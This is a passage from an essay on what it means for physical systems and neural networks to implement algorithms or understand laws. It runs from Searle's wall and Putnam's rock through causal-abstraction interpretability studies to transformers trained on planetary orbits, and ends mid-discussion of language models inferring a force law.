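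Accounts of understanding as an ability help to explain why. One ability they usually list is handling new cases, which planets do very well. If Mars were put into an orbit that no planet had ever followed, it would immediately move exactly as the law of gravity requires, without any training. But the only case Mars ever handles is its own. An astronomer who understands the law can apply it to a comet, a moon of Jupiter or an imaginary planet. She can also work out where Mars was on a night in 1609, predict what would happen to its orbit if the sun suddenly lost half its mass, and explain why Mars moves fastest when it is nearest the sun.

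Someone who understands elliptical orbits can make some predictions without calculating. From a drawing of a long, thin orbit with the sun near one end, they can tell where a comet will move quickly and where it will move slowly. De Regt and Dieks require this kind of qualitative foresight for intelligibility. Mars makes no predictions and reaches each position only by travelling there, taking 687 days to go around the sun. Its position next year is not a forecast that could be wrong.

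A space agency computer that runs the same equations is a more complicated case. Its numbers represent Mars, at least to the people who use them, and they can be wrong if someone enters the wrong starting position. It can also calculate in a fraction of a second where Mars will be next year. But it may have no more insight into the orbit than the planet does. A program can calculate one set of positions and velocities after another and still be unable to explain why a spacecraft will arrive early, or to apply the law of gravity to a problem its programmers did not set up.

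## A wall said to run a computer program

Campbell and Yang's conclusion about the solar system depends on a labelling scheme that works for every arrangement of the planets. If a scheme didn't have to work for every arrangement, one could find almost any computation in almost any object. This matters for neural networks because a researcher who reports finding an algorithm in one may have supplied it herself.

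### Searle's wall

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a popular word processor of the time. A wall contains a vast number of moving molecules, and he thought that some pattern in their movements must have the same formal structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that a brain runs.

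Searle starts from the way people define computers. Alan Turing's abstract machine writes and erases 0s and 1s on a tape. Someone who opens a laptop finds only parts that can be treated as 0s and 1s, such as a circuit that is always at either 4 volts or 7. Other philosophers had concluded that one could build a computer out of cats, mice and cheese, or out of trained pigeons. Searle points out that nobody says this about carburettors, because a carburettor has to produce a particular physical effect. If a computer is anything to which someone can assign 0s and 1s, then everything is a computer, and calling the brain one doesn't help explain how it works.

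### Putnam's construction, worked on a rock

Searle gave no method for finding WordStar in the wall, but Hilary Putnam had published one for simpler programs two years earlier, in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988). Putnam claimed to prove that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed number of states and a rule for which state comes next.

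The proof assumes that an object is never in the same total physical state twice. Light and gravity from its changing surroundings keep reaching it, so even a rock is slightly different from one minute to the next. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through the construction in detail and accepts this assumption for the sake of argument.

Take a machine with three states, A, B and C, and the rule that A leads to B, B to C, and C back to A. It can find remainders. If it starts in A and takes n steps, it will finish in A if n is a multiple of three, in B if dividing n by three leaves 1, and in C if it leaves 2. To make a rock do this, we put it on a table at noon and record its complete physical state every minute, calling the states s0, s1, s2 and so on. Then we write a key:

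| Label | Physical states of the rock |
|---|---|
| A | s0, s3, s6, s9, ... |
| B | s1, s4, s7, s10, ... |
| C | s2, s5, s8, s11, ... |

Under this key the rock goes through A, B, C, A, B, C, just as the rule requires. If we swap the labels B and C, the same sequence of rock states runs the machine backwards. Both labelings rely only on the rock's states all being different.

Suppose we want to use the rock to find the remainder when 100 is divided by three. We wait until 1.40 p.m., examine the rock and find it in s100. The key lists s100 under B, so the remainder is 1, which is correct. But to know where to put s100, whoever wrote the key had to divide 100 by three or count round the letters, so they had done all the computing before we looked anything up.

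For comparison, a cardboard disc has three sectors marked A, B and C, and a ratchet turns it one sector a minute. The disc's key has three entries, and the person who wrote them doesn't need to know how to divide.

Putnam was arguing against the view that having a mind consists in running the right program. If a rock runs every program, on that view a rock has a mind, so he concluded that the view must be wrong.

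### What Chalmers requires

Chalmers objects that the key covers only what actually happened. Under the machine's rule, A leads to B however the machine gets into A. But if a cloud had crossed the sun at 12.03, the rock would have been in a state that the key doesn't mention. Copeland's ban on labels invented after the event rules out the rock for much the same reason. Chalmers does not object that "s0 or s3 or s6" is an unnatural sort of state, since he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states.

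Many automata also have states they never reach on a particular run. Putnam's key reproduces one run, which Chalmers calls a trace, and very different machines can produce the same trace.

Chalmers shows that a defender of Putnam can get round both objections. Suppose the object contains a clock, a part that goes through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, a part that stays wherever someone sets it (perhaps a mark on a rock). The defender labels the clock's states as before for the run with the dial at 1. If that run never reaches some state of the automaton, he uses the clock's states with the dial at 2 for a run that starts there, and continues with further dial settings until he has covered every state. Every transition is now reliable, including the ones that never occur. So anything with a clock and a dial runs every automaton of this kind.

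Chalmers locates the fault in the automata, which take no input and so can do only one thing from any starting state. A machine that takes input is harder to implement. A turnstile, for example, unlocks if it gets a coin and stays locked if someone only pushes it. Coins don't affect the clock in the rock, so no key can match its states to a turnstile's.

There is still a way around this requirement if the object records all its inputs. Chalmers imagines a machine that outputs 0 whatever number it receives, and another that checks whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If the first machine has a dial and an input record, one can label its possible records with the stages of the prime test, and by the definition so far it is testing for primes. Chalmers finds this hard to believe, and to fix the definition he looks at the machine's parts.

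David Chalmers describes a combinatorial state automaton, in which a state is a list of values, one for each part, and a rule specifies how each part's next value depends on the others. An object runs the automaton only if each value on the list corresponds to a separate region of the object, and the regions affect one another as the rule requires in every combination. Ten parts that can each be on or off have 1,024 combinations, and each combination fixes the next value of all ten parts, so the object has to satisfy 10,240 conditions. Nobody can satisfy them by adjusting labels one moment at a time, because the label for one part has to stay the same whatever the other parts are doing. A wall has no realistic chance of meeting the conditions for the word processor WordStar.

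Chalmers admits that his definition still isn't quite right. It would let in an object in which every part records the previous state of all the parts. With three parts, such an object would triple in size at each step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. No such object could exist in practice, but a good definition should still exclude it. The definition may also be too strict, because ordinary computers move stored values around in memory rather than keeping each one in a fixed region.

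### What is left for the observer

On Chalmers's account, every object runs a trivial machine with a single state, and one computer may run several programs at once, so an observer can still choose which one to talk about. But whether an object runs a given program is a fact about the object.

Searle had already conceded that a tighter definition would probably exclude the wall, but he thought this would make no difference. He wrote that "computational states are not discovered within the physics, they are assigned to the physics." He compared computers to chairs. We might find an object in nature shaped like a chair, but it functions as a chair only if somebody uses it or regards it as one.

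The object in the comparison has its shape before anyone sits on it, and Searle grants that we might likewise discover a pattern of events in a brain with the same form as a run of a text editor. Chalmers's conditions describe a pattern of this kind. He and Searle disagree about whether having the pattern is enough to count as computing, but a researcher looking for structure in a network can leave that question open.

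Searle also objects that such a pattern explains nothing. People do say that a key deleted a line because the computer was running one text editor and not another. He thinks this is really a remark about the computer's programmers, like saying that a book opens with happy families because it is *Anna Karenina*. This account fits a trained network badly, since nobody wrote the network's algorithm. Searle would presumably conclude that citing the algorithm explains nothing about the network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) starts from a different idea of explanation, in which we explain an event by finding what would have made a difference to it. On this view, if changing a step of the algorithm corresponds to a change in the network, and the output changes accordingly, the algorithm does explain the output.

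Other critics think Chalmers requires too much. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker version of Putnam's result, that every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run over a limited time. Chalmers mentions a related puzzle that Tim Maudlin raised in 1989. If someone blocked a connection in your brain that was not then in use, it is hard to see how your experience could change. But the block would change what your brain would have done in other circumstances, so on Chalmers's definition it would also change which program your brain was running.

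This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that running a program produces consciousness. It is a much smaller problem for understanding, at least if understanding is an ability. A mechanic who understands diesel engines still understands them on a day when she sees none, because of what she would do if one came in.

### Patterns that are there whether or not anyone notices

In "Real Patterns" (1991), Daniel Dennett proposed a way to tell whether a pattern is in the data or only in the observer's mind. On his account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete listing, even if nobody has thought of that description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's idea of structure as compressibility is very close to this.

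A row of 1,200 lamps might repeat the pattern off, on, on. Listing their states one by one takes 1,200 bits, where each bit is a 0 for off or a 1 for on. The instruction "repeat 011 400 times" has 20 characters, so it takes 160 bits at 8 bits per character.

The pattern can survive some faults. If 30 of the lamps are the wrong way round, we can add a list of their positions. Each position takes 11 bits, so the list takes 330 bits and the whole description takes 490. With 100 faulty lamps, the list takes 1,100 bits and the total is 1,260, which is longer than the plain listing. A shorter method is to number every possible set of 100 lamps and give the number of the right set. This takes about 490 bits, for a total of about 650, plus a few words to explain the method. The pattern is therefore still present with 100 faults, although the list of positions was too long to reveal it. If each lamp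 is as likely to be wrong as right, no code can be expected to beat the plain listing.

The rock fails Dennett's test. To describe what the rock does in an afternoon as a run of the remainder machine, we need the machine's rule, which is short, and a key with an entry for every minute. That key is as long as the list of labels that the rule was supposed to replace. The disc's key would still have only three lines if the run lasted a year.

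The choice of language seems to let the observer back in, though. "Repeat 011 400 times" is short partly because English has a word for repeating. Someone could invent a language in which the single letter Q stood for everything the rock did that afternoon, labels included. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov and others showed in the 1960s that there is a limit to this. For any two general-purpose programming languages U and V,

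K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

Here K_U(x) is the length of the shortest program in U that prints the data x, and K_V(x) is the same for V. The constant c is the length of a program, written in U, that translates from V, so it depends on the two languages but not on the data. If c is 10,000 bits, it hardly matters for a row of a billion lamps, and a strong pattern in such a row will show up in either language. The formula also applies to a language with the letter Q, but c is then large because the translator has to contain the full record of the afternoon.

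For a row of 20 lamps, however, c can be larger than everything else put together, so whether there is a pattern depends on the language the observer chooses. That choice matters very little when there is plenty of data. No program can find the shortest description of arbitrary data, so nobody can be sure of having found every pattern, however much data there is.

The same data can contain more than one real pattern. Dennett allowed that one person might describe some data with a simple rule and many exceptions, and another with a complicated rule and few exceptions. Both could predict well, and he thought there might be no further fact about which of them was right.

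### Matching any algorithm to almost any network

Interpretability researchers use a formal requirement, called causal abstraction, that is much like Chalmers's. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing one of the algorithm's intermediate steps has the same effect as making the corresponding change inside the network. Geiger and colleagues propose it as an account of what it means for any system to run a program.

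They illustrate it with a network that takes four inputs, each 0 or 1. It should answer "yes" if both pairs of inputs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm checks each pair in turn and compares the results. In the network, one unit computes the first input minus the second, another computes the second minus the first, and both replace negative results with zero. The two units are equal only when the first pair matches, so the mapping for the algorithm's first step is whether the units are equal.

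To test the mapping, researchers run the network on 1, 1 and 0, 1. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no". They then run it on an input whose first pair is 0, 1, copy the values of the two units into the original run and let it finish. The later steps should now proceed as if neither pair matches, so the algorithm predicts "yes". The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps in which the network's answer agrees with the algorithm's.

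Larger networks usually spread a piece of information over many units. Researchers therefore train an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates, convert the result back into activations and let the network finish its computation. They adjust the map until the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible. Most researchers have allowed only linear maps, in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones.

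Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without that restriction, and under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task. The proof relies mainly on two of these assumptions. Every layer must keep enough information to tell all the inputs apart, and every layer must have, for each possible output, some pattern of activations that leads to it. A sufficiently complicated map can then work out the input from the activations, much as the key for the rock picks out the minute, and send each swap to a pattern that gives the answer the algorithm requires.

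The theorem covers networks that can do the task, but in experiments the method also worked on networks that could not do it. Sutter and colleagues first tested a small network on a version of the matching task whose inputs are short lists of numbers. With random weights and no training, its output agreed with the algorithm's on over 80 per cent of swaps under their most complex map.

They then tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The algorithm checks which of the two people is doing the giving and names the other. With random weights, models of every size matched the algorithm on 100 per cent of swaps. The two smallest models never learned the task, however long they were trained, and matched the algorithm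 less well after training than before.

A network with random weights hasn't learned to work out who got the mango, but it preserves the words of the sentence in a scrambled form. The alignment map can learn to work out the answer from those words, so the map does the computing, as the key does in the case of the rock.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find it. For one algorithm, which starts by copying the first input of the matching task, agreement stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small.

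### Limits on the mapping

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps, to which the theorem doesn't apply. Their results looked much more sensible. The largest Pythia model starts to get the mango sentences right after about 3,000 training steps, and agreement under a linear map rose roughly in line with the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them to think the model stores the information linearly, but that they cannot turn the intuition into an argument. The dilemma in their title arises because other researchers have found networks that appear to store some information in non-linear ways, which a linear map would miss.

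Linear maps are not entirely safe either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are". They add a unit that registers whether the subject of the sentence is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. Suppose this unit, g, is −1 for "the man" and +1 for "the woman". Suppose also that another quantity, n, determines the verb, with "is" for negative values and "are" for positive ones, and that n is −0.5 for both subjects. A linear map can use n + g and n − g as its new coordinates:

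| | g | n | n + g | n − g | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | is |
| The woman | +1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | is |
| The man, with n + g from the woman | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | are |

Swapping one coordinate has changed the verb. A researcher who looked only at swaps like this might conclude that the model uses gender to decide between singular and plural, although by design it cannot. Changing g alone would expose the mistake, because it would have no effect. Real models don't contain units this obviously idle, but *Parasite Features* found the same kind of false match in trained models, both for grammatical agreement and for adding two-digit numbers.

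Some researchers add further conditions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps that cannot stretch their input, so they cannot amplify a faint trace into a strong signal. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network can agree with an algorithm under interventions even when it is unclear where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is located. A stricter kind of causal abstraction assigns each variable a separate block of the network, which is in effect Chalmers's demand for separate parts.

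One can also test the map on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, agreement was low. The map had captured something about particular names, such as Juana and Kristi, rather than a general way to identify who gives and who receives. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue for deciding which mappings to allow in the context of generalisation and prediction. The key for the rock would fail such a test because it has no entries for the rock's future states. But the test must be demanding, because the maps for untrained networks did succeed on new sentences with familiar names.

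Dennett's criterion suggests another approach, which is to count the length of the map as part of the explanation. A three-line algorithm is not a short account of a network if it needs a map with thousands of adjustable numbers. Researchers had the same problem with powerful probes. Sutter and colleagues note that one proposed solution was to measure a probe's description length, but that researchers never agreed on an answer.

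### Many explanations of one small network

Even a good set of rules for mappings might allow more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined networks so small that they could check nearly all the possibilities. They trained one, with two inputs and two hidden layers of three units, to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. There are many ways to do this with simple logical steps. For example, one can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or check whether either input is 1 while the other is 0.

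They first searched the network's sub-networks, or circuits, and found 85 that computed the function perfectly with everything else removed. For each circuit, they counted the ways of reading its units as logical steps that were consistent with the activations. There were 536 on average and more than 45,000 in all. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each could be running. They found 159 places that passed every swap test, including some for each algorithm.

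As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the typical number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the number of places for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several functions at once reduced these numbers, presumably because the network had less spare capacity, but they stopped falling at about four functions. In a bigger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

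Some of these figures are less alarming than they look, because a circuit that can do the task alone is not necessarily what the whole network relies on, and a network with more parts than it needs may well contain several such circuits. This explanation does not cover the 159 places, which had passed tests on the intact network. The problem may not be limited to toy networks. Méloux and colleagues accept that it might disappear in large language models, but they think anyone who believes it does should show why.

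Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters that more than one explanation succeeds. Any of the successful explanations may be enough for people who want to predict or control a network, just as physicists use two formulations of mechanics that give the same predictions. People who want to know what the network is really doing will need stricter tests. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in these experiments, so Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, or to pass several different kinds of test.

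The network still differs from the wall because, under a fixed set of rules for mappings, a proposed explanation of the network can fail, and most of the places one might look for an algorithm do not contain it. But among the explanations that pass, a researcher will naturally prefer one she can follow, and a colleague with different training might prefer another.

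## A neural network trained to predict orbits

Kepler could predict where Mars would be, while Mars follows its ellipse without predicting anything. A neural network trained on orbits also makes predictions, although it was not taught about ellipses or gravity. One group of researchers tested such a network for Newton's law and found only nonsense. Another group changed the training and found signs of either Kepler's ellipse or Newton's force, depending on how much of the past the network was given.

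### Ten million solar systems

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts the paths of planets as well as Kepler did has also learned what causes those paths, as Newton did. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They ignored the planets' pull on one another, so every planet moved in an exact ellipse, and they used Kepler's equation to calculate its position over time. Each solar system became a sequence of positions at intervals of either a week or six months.

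The network was a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, with 109 million weights. Transformers usually work with tokens, items from a fixed vocabulary such as words or parts of words. To make a vocabulary out of positions, Vafa and colleagues divided each axis into 7,000 bins about 2 million kilometres wide. They trained the network on 20 billion tokens, and its only task was to predict the next one.

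The network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems that were not in its training data. R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Even 100 steps ahead, the network's squared error was about a thousandth of the squared error from assuming that the planet had stood still.

### What a learner assumes

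Someone told that 3, 5 and 7 belong to a set might guess that it contains the odd numbers or the primes. Both guesses fit, and the choice between them reflects how the person thinks about numbers. Vafa and colleagues apply the same idea to networks. A few examples don't determine the answers for new cases, so a network has to extrapolate, and its inductive bias is the kind of pattern it tends to assume. They call their test an inductive bias probe, although it examines only how the network behaves after a little more training, not its activations.

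A counter that moves between two squares, 1 and 2, illustrates the idea. It starts on square 1, and each move is "right", "left" or "stay". The sequences "right, stay" and "right, left, right" both leave it on square 2, while "right, left" leaves it on square 1. Suppose a network has learned to predict which moves can come next. The researchers label the squares 0 or 1, tossing a coin for each. They then fine-tune the network, meaning they train it briefly on some sequences to produce the label of the square where each one ends, and have it label other sequences. They repeat this many times, each time starting from the original network and tossing the coins again.

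If the network labels each sequence by the square where it ends, it will give "right, stay" and "right, left, right" the same label in every round. It will give "right, stay" and "right, left" different labels in about half the rounds, because the two coins come up different about half the time. A network that went by the last move would fail the first check. One that gave every sequence the same label would pass the first check but fail the second, so the researchers need both.

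The networks that Vafa and colleagues trained on this game did well with two squares and less well as the number rose to five, even though their top predicted move was always legal. The transformer did worse than the other four designs.

For a planet, the counterpart of the square is a list of six numbers that give its position and velocity relative to its star, and the masses of the planet and star. In each of 100 rounds, the researchers defined a quantity as a randomly weighted sum of these numbers and fine-tuned a copy of the orbit network to predict it from 100 examples. They compared the copies with an "oracle", a model that received the six numbers directly. The copies often gave similar answers for planets in very different states, and different answers for planets in nearly the same state.

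### Five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues also tested the network on the force between a planet and its star, which by Newton's law is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ is the mass of the planet and m₂ the mass of the star. They fine-tuned the network on our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the points, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor. Next they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They took five samples of its predictions and ran a symbolic regression on each. This is a program that searches through formulas for a short one that fits, here by combining r and the two masses using addition, multiplication, reciprocals, exponentials, sines and cosines. Newton's law was well within its reach, but the search returned a different formula for each sample, including these two:

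F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. When the researchers ran the same search on an oracle's predictions, the search found Newton's law all five times.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it makes up a new law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network. If its predictions follow no simple formula, the search will return a formula that reflects accidental features of each sample. The network may therefore have had no law of gravity at all, rather than the five that the formulas suggest.

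The oracle also had the advantage of being given each planet's mass, which can hardly be inferred from the planet's path because the sun accelerates heavy and light planets equally. To make up for this, the researchers included two true force values from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose masses can be inferred from their motion because both bodies visibly move. The search then returned m₁/eʳ, which does get weaker with distance but is still not Newton's law.

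To predict a force, the oracle finds the two most similar states among its examples and combines their forces. Nobody would credit such a crude method with understanding gravity. A model can therefore pass the force test without understanding anything, as long as it has the right six numbers to compare. Failing the test is more informative, because a physicist who had Newton's law would apply it as soon as she recognised what the numbers were.

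### Whether the test spoiled the evidence

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so what researchers find afterwards might not have been true of the original network. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment without changing the weights. They trained a linear probe to read the force from the network's activations. On 50 sets of orbits from outside the range of the training data, the probe's readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. A probe that used the planets' positions directly had a correlation of only 0.45, so much of the first probe's accuracy came from the network's computation. After fine-tuning in the style of Vafa and colleagues, the network's own force predictions had a correlation of 0.05.

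A symbolic regression on the probe's readings returned 1/r² plus a leftover term that depends on distance and the star's mass. Internò and colleagues treat the leftover term as noise and conclude that the network contained Newton's law until fine-tuning erased it. They attribute the network's loss of information about distance and speed to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. This can't be the whole explanation, because the force depends on distance whatever the star's mass.

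Both findings could be right. Internò and colleagues examined what the network contained before it had to learn anything new, while Vafa and colleagues examined what it did when it had to learn something new from little data. A network might contain 1/r² in an easily readable form and still not use it when learning a closely related task. If understanding is the ability to handle new cases, that would be a serious shortcoming, however good the probe's readings were.

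### Letting the network see less of the past

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) suspected that the network's design had made Newton's law hard to learn, so they changed three things.

Liu and colleagues first examined how the network represents the bins. In a transformer, each token starts out as a random list of numbers, so nothing indicates that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501, and the network has to learn the layout of space from examples. When they tried to read each bin's position from the lists in the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, the R² was only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. If the network represents positions imprecisely, it will also represent the distances between them imprecisely, along with anything that depends on 1/r².

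In smaller experiments with waves instead of orbits, they found that the error in the learned layout was roughly

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Doubling the number of bins makes the error about 2.5 times as large, and doubling the data makes it about 2.2 times smaller. A fine grid therefore needs a great deal of data. The simplest solution is to drop the bins and give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

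Vafa and colleagues had tried ordinary numbers and got worse results than with bins. Liu and colleagues think this was because errors accumulate. To predict a long stretch of an orbit, a network has to use each prediction as the starting point for the next, and small errors build up until the simulated planet falls into the sun or flies away. Bins hide some of these errors by rounding, as digital circuits do. Liu and colleagues' second change was therefore to add random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network had to learn to make good predictions from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins, however much training data there was.

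The third change was to the number of past positions the network could see. Newton's law needs only two. If the time between observations is Δt and the sun's pull gives the planet an acceleration **a**, then to a good approximation

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + **a** Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term bends it towards the sun. Liu and colleagues use units in which GM is 1 and Δt is 0.2. Suppose a planet in a circular orbit of radius 1 was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). A straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The acceleration is 1, and 1 × 0.2² is 0.04, so gravity moves the prediction 0.04 towards the sun, to (0.980, 0.199). This agrees with the true position to three decimal places.

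With a longer record, one can predict the orbit without any force. The formula for an ellipse with the sun at the origin can be rewritten as

r = p − ux − vy

where x and y are the planet's coordinates, r is its distance from the sun, and p, u and v are fixed for each orbit. Three past positions are enough to work out these three numbers, and further positions help to average out the noise. The next position is then a matter of continuing around the ellipse at the right speed.

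Liu and colleagues trained one network that could see two past positions and another that could see 100. They used linear probes to look for the force in each, and also for the dimensions and direction of the ellipse. The R² values were:

| Past positions visible | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues call the network with the short view Newtonian and the one with the long view Keplerian. Networks with intermediate views gave intermediate results. Longer views also led to more accurate predictions many steps ahead, which they attribute to a calculation from the ellipse being less sensitive to noise than one from two neighbouring points.

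Every star in this experiment had the same mass, so the force depended only on where the planet was. The Newtonian network therefore could not learn how gravity depends on mass, which is half of Newton's law.

### Whether the networks use the force and the ellipse

Liu and colleagues describe the knowledge they found as implicit because the network never outputs an equation. They also point out that researchers who use a probe must already know what they are looking for. Their main evidence comes only from probes, without interventions, so it doesn't show whether either network uses the information the probes detect.

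There is good reason to expect that the Newtonian network uses the force the probe reads. Continuing in a straight line takes only a subtraction, so the network only has to work out the sun's pull. Researchers could test this precisely by altering the activations in the example above so that the probe's reading of the force rises from 1 to 2. The predicted position should then move another 0.04 towards the sun.

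The Keplerian network is harder to judge, partly because of experiments by Liao and Cao (2026) in *The Objective Decides*. They trained networks to predict the next state of various physical systems, then looked for quantities that stay constant during the motion, such as energy. In a network trained on a pendulum, a linear probe recovered the energy with an R² of 1.00. Liao and Cao then replaced the part of the activations that the probe used with the corresponding part from a pendulum with a different energy. The network's prediction hardly changed, and the small changes that occurred had a correlation of −0.01 with the change in energy. For a system with inverse-square gravity, the probe's R² was 0.80 and the correlation was −0.02.

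This matters for the ellipse because, around a given star, a planet's energy per kilogram is −GM/2a, where a is half the orbit's long axis, so the energy and the size of the orbit can each be calculated from the other. A probe may well find the size of the orbit in a network that doesn't use it. But the networks that Liao and Cao trained on the pendulum and on gravity received the system's complete state, including velocity, and didn't need to work out the energy. Fitting an ellipse would be more useful to a network given 100 noisy positions and no velocities. Liao and Cao also warn that changing one direction in the activations can miss copies of the same information elsewhere. To settle the question, someone would have to intervene on the networks that Liu and colleagues trained. *Physics Steering* (2025) describes interventions on a much larger physics network called Walrus, in which researchers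 add a direction representing a physical concept to the activations and see how the simulation changes.

### Why physicists prefer Newton

If interventions confirmed the probes' readings, one network would be computing a force and the other an ellipse. Either claim could be false under a fixed set of rules for mappings, and its truth would not depend on who was looking.

It is less clear that the difference makes one network better than the other. Liu and colleagues write that simple design choices determine whether an AI becomes "a curve-fitter or a physicist", and by a physicist they mean Newton. Yet the networks were trained to predict, and the Keplerian one predicts better over long stretches. An astronomer in 1650, without Newton's law, would have tried both networks and kept the Keplerian one. Liu and colleagues tried limiting the network's view to two positions because they already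 knew that Newtonian mechanics needs only two.

One might hope to rank the networks by how well their methods compress the data. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) connects understanding with making this sum as small as possible:

L(M) + L(D|M)

Here L(M) is the length of the model and L(D|M) is the length of the extra information needed to recover the data from it. Kepler's and Newton's methods nearly tie by this measure on the orbits that Liu and colleagues used. Kepler's method requires four numbers for each orbit: the length of the long axis, the eccentricity, the direction of the long axis and the planet's starting point. Newton's also requires four, two for the starting position and two for the starting velocity. Either method takes only a few lines to write down.

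Newton's law of gravity has an advantage over Kepler's laws when the data include other cases, such as a comet that passes the sun once and never returns, a cannonball, or two planets that disturb each other's orbits. Newton's law covers them all. Physicists rate his insight above Kepler's because they know about such cases, but the networks were trained only on single planets in elliptical orbits.

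Liu and colleagues could reply that the Newtonian network would cope better with situations unlike its training, though they only speculate that it would. The comet would make a good test. A network that computes the sun's pull at each step should predict the comet's path out of the solar system, at least at distances like those in its training data, while a network that fits ellipses should wrongly predict that the comet returns. If that happened, the Newtonian network would have an ability that the other lacks, and that ability would belong to the network regardless of what physicists admire.

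The Keplerian network may also deserve more credit than the word "curve-fitter" suggests. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses Kepler's ellipse as an example of an advance in understanding. It compares two imagined machines that predict the position of Mars. One draws smooth curves through the planet's recorded positions in the sky, and the other derives those positions from an ellipse in space with the sun at one focus. Kepler understood more once he could derive a long table of observations from a compact model. If the Keplerian network really uses the ellipse, it is more like the second machine.

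### What a network can teach about planets

The philosopher Emily Sullivan has argued that link uncertainty, her term for a lack of evidence connecting a model with the phenomenon, is a bigger obstacle to learning about the world from a neural network than the obscurity of its inner workings. A network that recognises skin cancer in photographs can contribute to understanding even if nobody can follow its calculations, because doctors have independent evidence that the appearance of a mole is related to cancer.

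The orbit networks support her point. If someone could follow every step of the Newtonian network and found that it computes an inverse-square force, they would know what the network had learned from a simulator in which Liu and colleagues had put that force. The evidence that real planets behave the same way comes from centuries of astronomy. The link between the network and real planets is strong only because physicists already knew the law, so they can't learn anything new about gravity from the network.

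Vafa and colleagues could dismiss cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) as nonsense because they knew the right answer. If a biologist who didn't know the right answer extracted an equally odd formula from a network trained on cells, she would have to find out whether it was a discovery or an accident of the sample. Examining the network would not be enough to tell her, so she would have to do experiments on cells.

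Even a close match with a known law can be weak evidence of insight. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes a network trained on simulated orbits without physical labels. The paper compares frequencies in the network's internal activity with the sizes of the orbits, and finds that frequency is proportional to size raised to the power −1.4991. In Kepler's third law the exponent is −1.5, so a planet four times as far from the sun takes eight times as long to go around. But the orbits in the training data already obey this law, and anything that accurately reproduces their timing will obey it too. The researchers themselves came up with the comparison between frequency and size.

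### Language models and the astronomer's task

The orbit networks only had to continue a sequence, while an astronomer also has to find the law behind it. Researchers have tried asking language models to find such laws.

Vafa and colleagues gave three reasoning models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them. The models had to fill in the other 440 values. The instructions said that the planet was orbiting the sun, but not that the numbers were forces. In one example, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) and the number is 0.0000291. The squared distance from the sun is about 728, and multiplying it by the number gives 0.0212. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is about 657. If the product is the same at every position, the missing number there is 0.0212/657,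 or about 0.0000323.

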